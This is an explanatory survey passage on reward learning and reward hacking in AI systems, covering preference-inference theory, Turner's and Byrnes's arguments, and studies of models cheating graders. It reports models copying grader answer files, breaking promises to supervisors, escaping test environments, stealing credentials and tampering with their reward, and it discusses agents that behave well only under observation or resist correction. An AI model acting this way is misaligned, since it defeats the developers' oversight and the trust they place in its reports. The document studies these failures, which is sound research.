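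Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any data that depends only on the expected value of actions, including demonstrations by optimal experts. Wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, the learned reward can give an action any average value. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

Comparisons between short pieces of behavior, including single steps, leave less uncertainty about the reward, because people can directly judge a dead battery to be worse than a working one. If people make unlimited comparisons, and their choices follow a known pattern of random error, the comparisons determine the reward for every step that is possible in the training environment. The errors help because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another. If a person chooses A over B 73 percent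 of the time, and the log of the odds equals the difference in reward, A is better by log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The choices of a person who never made a mistake would show only that A is better, not by how much, so they wouldn't settle whether A is worth a risk.

The calculation works only if the agent knows how the errors arise, because the same choices can support very different conclusions under different assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like, such as someone who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. One model assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero. An observer can then find the best choice by predicting whatever the person chose last, with a total loss at most 1 greater than the person's. But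 no method can recover the rewards themselves, so the observer would not know what to offer when there are no thrillers. A second model assumes that the person's choices follow the log-odds rule above more and more closely. Simple averages of past choices then recover the rewards.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove those assumptions altogether. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what the person wants and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. They assume the agent knows the environment and has perfect knowledge of the person's policy π, so it can learn nothing more from further observation or better prediction. It must find the pair for which p(R) = π.

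Any reward function R is consistent with a person's observed policy π, because some planner (a way of turning rewards into behavior) ignores R and produces π anyway. Someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and be good at getting what they like, hate cake and always fail to avoid it, or want nothing and eat cake by reflex. An agent that acts on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward consistent with everything it has seen makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

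Scientists usually handle this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that it favors the wrong answers. Three of the simplest pairs are:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
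- a planner that takes whichever action pays least, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

Any sensible pair of a planner p and a reward function R has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner minimizes reward instead of maximizing it. Both pairs produce the same behavior, and the reversed one takes only two extra minus signs to describe, so choosing the simpler pair can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

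It is a conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the three above. The argument for it is informal and points, for example, to how much detail it takes to describe when and how strongly irrelevant numbers sway people. The result about reversed values does not depend on this conjecture. Both results allow for odd programming languages in which the correct pair happens to be short, but picking such a language would require already knowing the answer.

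People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. A very capable agent could learn to predict how people judge each other's motives, but to act on those predictions it would also need to assume that the judgments are correct, and someone has to build that assumption in. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behavior that the agent has to interpret.

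A more basic objection is that a person may not have a utility function to learn. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), an agent that is unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that one exists. If someone neither prefers one of two careers nor is indifferent between them, their preferences violate the completeness condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. No single reward then represents those preferences, but an assistance game would still settle on one.

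### Small errors in training and large losses in use

Even with the right model of the person, a learned reward will contain errors. Developers check the reward by measuring its average error on data, which poorly predicts how an agent that maximizes the reward will behave.

Without the rescue penalty, the can robot's reward is too high by 1.5 for searching on a low battery and correct everywhere else. If such searches make up 1 percent of the steps in the data, the average error is only 0.015, but an agent that maximizes this reward still searches whenever its battery is low. If they make up 0.01 percent, the average error is a hundred times smaller, but the agent loses just as much true reward. So no average error is low enough to be safe for every dataset.

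Better data coverage would guarantee a limit on the loss. If each combination of state and action made up at least 10 percent of the data, an average error of 0.015 would mean an error of at most 0.15 for any combination, and the bound for uniformly small errors would limit the loss to 3. In a large environment, though, each combination makes up a tiny share of the data, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

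The remedy is to collect data from the situations the optimized agent reaches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this in rounds. An algorithm trains an agent on the current proxy, people compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, and the algorithm adjusts the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. For the can robot, the first round would produce dead batteries, which people would object to.

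The tests used four simulated tasks, including the traffic, epidemic and diabetes problems from Pan and colleagues, with simulated preferences instead of human ones. In every task the method matched or beat the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch. Some of the other methods got worse as they received more preferences, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. Training a new agent for longer on the repaired reward maintained or improved performance in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but performance eventually declined in the diabetes task.

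### Updating the reward during use

Marklund and colleagues bound how many bits a safe reward must carry, but their bound does not cover rewards that people update during use. They list three ways an agent that keeps learning could do better: the designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment may contain evidence about what the designer wants.

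In the off-switch game, the person doesn't have to rank every action that might be possible, because the robot proposes one that it already knows it can carry out. If the robot expects a yes with 70 percent probability, the person's answer carries about 0.9 bits of information and raises the expected value from 1 to 7.

An agent that escapes the bound may still be unsafe, and the positive results so far hold only under certain conditions. For one version of the repair method, the total loss over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the constant were 1, the loss ignoring those factors would be 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The proof assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features and that people's errors follow the log-odds rule. The version that performed well in the experiments leaves out the exploration that the proof requires.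 A separate theorem guarantees that this version does at least as well as the reference policy once the agent's behavior stops changing, if people's preferences contain no errors and meet some further conditions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers a person whose objective changes over time. It gives efficient algorithms with which the person and the assistant learn together, and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction α of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. If α were 0.6, the pair could fall short of the best policy by 40 percent indefinitely and still meet the guarantee.

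Guarantees about totals and averages can also hold even if an early round ends in disaster. If a robot runs down its battery, people can correct the reward before the next attempt, but an electricity company might not get a second attempt after a blackout that destroyed its grid. In such cases the person has to judge the agent's plan before the agent carries it out, which requires understanding the plan's consequences at least roughly as well as the agent does.

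The agent must also have an incentive to accept correction. An agent that maximizes its current R̂ and foresees a change to it has an incentive to prevent that change, like the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid that avoided its user. An agent in an assistance game has an incentive to accept the change, but only while its model of the person gives some probability to the person being right. Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

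## Rewards as training signals for learned systems

The can robot of the earlier examples has a reward function and plans to collect as much reward as possible. When developers train a language model, by contrast, a program called a *grader* scores the model's answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When people use the model, the parameters usually stay fixed and nothing computes a reward. The theorems about reward maximizers describe the model only if training has made it behave like a reward maximizer.

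### What a reward does during training

In a simple *policy gradient* method, the policy keeps a number θ for each action in a given state and chooses the action with a probability π proportional to e^θ. After the agent acts and receives a reward r, the algorithm changes the numbers by

+αr(1 − π) for the action taken, and −αrπ for each of the others

where α sets the size of the steps. The reward only scales these changes, and nothing in the policy has to represent it.

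Suppose the can robot learns this way. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting a can and 2 for tampering with its sensor by holding its gripper in front of it. A planner with a correct model would tamper at once, but the robot at first tampers only once in a million tries, and each can it collects makes tampering a little less likely. The chance that it tampers at all in 10,000 tries is therefore at most about 1 percent, so in at least 99 of 100 training runs it ends up collecting cans.

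Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training will not usually produce a reward optimizer, which is an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to the bin, which are mostly about trash. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press it again and put away less trash.

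Turner argues, against a common objection, that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success but produced animals that pursue other things, such as food. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally.

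Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table of estimated values and repeatedly updates each state's entry from the states it leads to, so a large reward anywhere eventually raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. Turner points out that if people learned this way, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would cross the world to get it. The guarantee requires the algorithm to take every possibility into account, and an agent that had to learn by trying every action would soon destroy itself.

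This is a good reason to doubt that training will discover exploits that are dangerous or very unlikely to occur by chance. It is less persuasive for exploits that are easy to try. If the robot made ten million tries and its chance of tampering stayed at one in a million, it would almost certainly tamper at least once. A language model also starts reinforcement learning with knowledge of tests and graders from the text it was trained on, so some exploits may not be rare to begin with.

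### Replies to Turner

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Turner's essay that a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor the first policy over time. The two policies score equally only if the reward matches the task perfectly throughout training, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that when people supply the reward, a system can almost always score slightly higher by working out what they will rate highly.

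The researcher Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. He argued that if reward and task completion occur together in an agent's early experience, the agent may come to value the task, the reward or both. An agent that mostly values the task and understands its situation may then avoid experiences that would change its values. Byrnes would therefore say that agents will not necessarily try to maximize reward, whereas Turner says they generally will not. Richard Ngo agreed that incomplete exploration can leave an agent with goals other than reward, but thought Turner had overstated how many researchers were making the mistake.

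Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize its reward, and later added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with a model. The essay also does not settle what happens when training starts from a language model.

Even if Turner is right, a faulty reward does damage, because training makes whatever behavior it rewards more common. The results on rising and falling true scores depend only on this effect, not on the agent caring about reward. The argument that agents seize their reward signal also requires the agent to keep pursuing reward in new situations, including by means that training never reinforced.

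### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known 2022 experiment in which an agent played a video game and was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This made no difference in the training levels, but an agent that runs to the right-hand end can miss a coin placed elsewhere.

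Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. The reward in this case was correct, but the bound for uniformly small errors still does not protect the designer, because the agent does not maximize that reward in the new levels.

Sorg's conclusion that the designer cannot improve on R_O fails for the same reason. It assumes that the agent follows the best policy under its reward in every situation. A designer who trains a policy on a limited set of situations may get better behavior by using a reward other than R_O, or by keeping R_O and changing the situations. In the coin game, always running right would have stopped earning the reward if the coin's position had varied between levels.

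### Byrnes's case for a field of reward design

Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximize and instead work on producing good cognition in the trained agent. In 2025 Byrnes argued that the reward function deserves its own research field. The argument concerns future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, as Byrnes believes the human brain does, and that plan with a model of the world.

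In an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function is a tiny part of the code with a very large effect. If programmers reversed the reward in AlphaZero, which learned to play board games this way, it would become as good at losing as it is at winning. Yet Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that the rest is about how to maximize it. Similarly, neuroscientists who work on AI study how rewards change the brain far more than they study which things the brain finds rewarding.

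Byrnes does not assume that the agent will pursue the reward itself. The agent's planner uses a learned *value function* to estimate how good each plan is, and that estimate can differ from the reward. People who have never taken an addictive drug often avoid it, although taking it would be rewarding, because they already value other things more. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. A programmer would find it hard to predict an agent that did this.

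Byrnes's proposal centers on the difference between rewards that depend only on an agent's behavior and its effects, which Byrnes calls *behaviorist*, and rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all rewards in current research are behaviorist. Their weakness is that a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 from an unnoticed theft and loses 100 from a noticed one. Stealing increases the agent's expected reward if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 101, and a more capable agent is better at lowering that chance. Byrnes expects agents trained this way to behave well under observation while looking for opportunities to do things like secretly copy themselves onto the internet.

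Curiosity bonuses are an existing example of the second kind, since they depend on what an agent has failed to predict. Byrnes thinks that human social motives are another. Someone who realizes an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels good then, though nothing around them has changed. People also feel pride when they imagine how their friends would see them. A reward like this can discourage theft even when nobody could find out.

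To give an AI such a reward, the designer would need a way to recognize thoughts about other people inside a model that the AI has learned for itself. This is a version of the problem that made the diamond maximizer fail. Errors in recognizing those thoughts would be errors in the reward, so training could favor thoughts that the designer's program misidentifies as the right ones. Byrnes has hypotheses about how the brain solves this problem but no finished design. Byrnes does not expect an automated search to supply one, because a search over reward functions is useless if every candidate leads to a dangerous agent.

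### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behavior.

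Telling the model in its prompt what the grader likes would not work well, because it may not believe the claim or may recognize a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers code with some feature f, such as a compact way of building lists, and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model responds. The measure is

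gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to satisfy a particular party, and it identified the correct party every time on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its task without it. The model broke its promise at these rates:

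| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints also sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

The study counts against Turner's expectation that reward will be at most a secondary motive, at least for a language model after extensive reinforcement learning. Turner's essay allows for two reasons reward might become a primary motive. Pretraining changes what the system starts with, and training on many different tasks can reinforce attention to reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. However, the measure does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues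 it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The rates also come from checkpoints without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

One transcript comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it shows that the behavior occurs but not how often.

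Moving the coin from level to level would discourage always running right, but more varied training may not discourage reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward also earns high reward in every new environment. If developers train against a bad behavior, such a model may learn only that the behavior now lowers its reward.

### What models learn from rewards they can cheat

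A language model that learns to cheat its grader may cheat only on the tasks where cheating was rewarded, or the habit may spread. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its own coding environments also showed misaligned behavior in tests unrelated to coding. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

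The experiments used programming problems so hard that a strong model solved only about 5 percent of them, and a checker with three known weaknesses. For example, a program could exit with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and included an instruction not to exploit them. Every model still learned to exploit them under most training settings. In the other version, the models read about the weaknesses in invented documents before training. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither OpenAI GPT-OSS model did.

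The wider effects were uneven. The most misaligned model in the second version gave misaligned responses 12.8 percent of the time on average across six tests, mostly because of a 65 percent rate on one test, Frame Colleague. Its rate on each of the other five was at most 5.5 percent. Training on the documents alone, before any cheating, had already increased misalignment in two of the four models.

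Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a larger penalty, one model still cheated but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. A penalty meant to keep the model close to trusted behavior can therefore make its written reasoning a less reliable sign of what it is doing.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations of recent security incidents, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorized attacks.

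The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and normal tests showed little sign of a problem. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current episode. So the model meets one condition of the argument that agents seize their reward signal, because it is willing to tamper, but it lacks the long horizon that would give it a reason to keep control.

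Models can learn to reward hack from supervised finetuning as well as from reinforcement learning. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on examples of mostly harmless cheating made it more likely to cheat in harmful ways. When the examples included only tasks without oversight, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating on tasks where cheating required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent.

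Some attempts to produce cheating have failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning runs in which measured cheating rose a fifth as fast as the reward, and no run within the group's budget produced high rates. Some of the apparent cheating was a genuine attempt at the task that passed a weak test by accident. A flaw in the reward affects training only if the model finds it, as with the can robot and its sensor.

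### Do more capable models cheat more?

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that reward hacking gets worse as models improve, because a stronger optimizer is better at finding behavior that earns more reward than it should. Pan and colleagues' experiments often fit this prediction. Comparisons between commercial models do not show the same pattern.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) tested models on hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack, and used a second model to read the records and flag violations. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI says this is because training methods matter too. Its rates are minimums because the second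 model can miss cases. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models cheated on office-like computing tasks that they could also do honestly. In one task, the model has to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. Cheating rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

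The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. Developers trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, about 180 tasks in all. V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time, which would correspond to 1 task, while R1-Zero's rate would correspond to 25. The difference is large, but the models' training after pretraining also differed in ways other than the use of reinforcement learning.

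Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This suggests why greater capability does not consistently raise or lower cheating. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it needs them less often because it can do more of its work honestly. Its cheating rate may fall on a fixed set of tasks and rise again when people give it harder ones.

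Other comparisons also give mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, o3 cheated by far the most across four scenarios, often after being told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the earlier Claude 3.7. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, reports that this model had the lowest cheating rates of those Anthropic compared on impossible coding problems, at 37.5 and 20 percent in two conditions. But Højmark and colleagues recount that the evaluation group METR, which had reported reward hacking by o3 in 2025, detected more cheating by OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

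In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker that compares models on reward hacking. The German news report *Reward-Hacking* (2026) says that some models cheat much less than their competitors. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

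These comparisons do not contradict Pan and colleagues, who held the faulty reward fixed and changed the network. Developers change the rewards, training tasks and safety training between commercial models, along with the capability. The o3 checkpoints, however, come from a single run, and the tendency to follow the grader grew across them.

The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each attempt could do. AISI once set up an exercise incorrectly, so no honest solution existed. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage because those systems were secure. A more capable model could cheat at the same rate and do more harm.

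### Better rewards or different instructions

Developers can make cheating rarer by removing opportunities for it. When Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, for instance by hiding the grader's files, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 88 percent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before. However, the changes did not alter the models themselves, which might cheat again in an environment without these protections.

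Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments is better evidence that rewards affect what a model becomes. Qi and colleagues think their model plausibly resembles what normal training would have produced if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking. They also warn that some cheating is likely to get past these efforts, and that it will become harder to remove as models improve.

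*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions that the model sees during training but not the reward. A model rewarded for an unwanted behavior is following instructions if they ask for that behavior, but it learns to disobey if they forbid it, as in Golechha and colleagues' first version. In the theorems, the reward and the environment determine which policies are optimal, so telling an agent that an exploit is acceptable would not change the optimal policies. Telling a language model the same thing can change what it learns from the reward, which supports Turner's view that a reward does not specify a goal by itself.

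The method has limits. Anthropic notes that it is hard to predict which instructions will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. It also mentions work from 2025 that used such instructions during reinforcement learning and reduced reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues consider the method a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted habits.

A third approach restricts how training may change the parameters. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the direction of the changes shifts much more in runs where a model learns to cheat than in clean runs. They allowed only changes in directions taken from clean training. On mathematics problems, this delayed the cheating and better preserved the model's performance, even though the flawed reward was still in place.

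Developers can also reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including tests in areas they weren't trained on, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. A reward-seeking model, though, may do well on such tests because it expects a grader to reward good conduct. Telling whether the results reflect beneficial traits or reward-seeking would take a test like Højmark and colleagues', which changes the model's beliefs about the grader.

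The public comparisons do not show which of these measures made the newest models cheat less. They measure how often finished models cheat, and a company that repaired its training environments may have changed its instructions and safety training at the same time. To find out how much each change contributed, developers would have to train copies of the same model that differ in only one of them.
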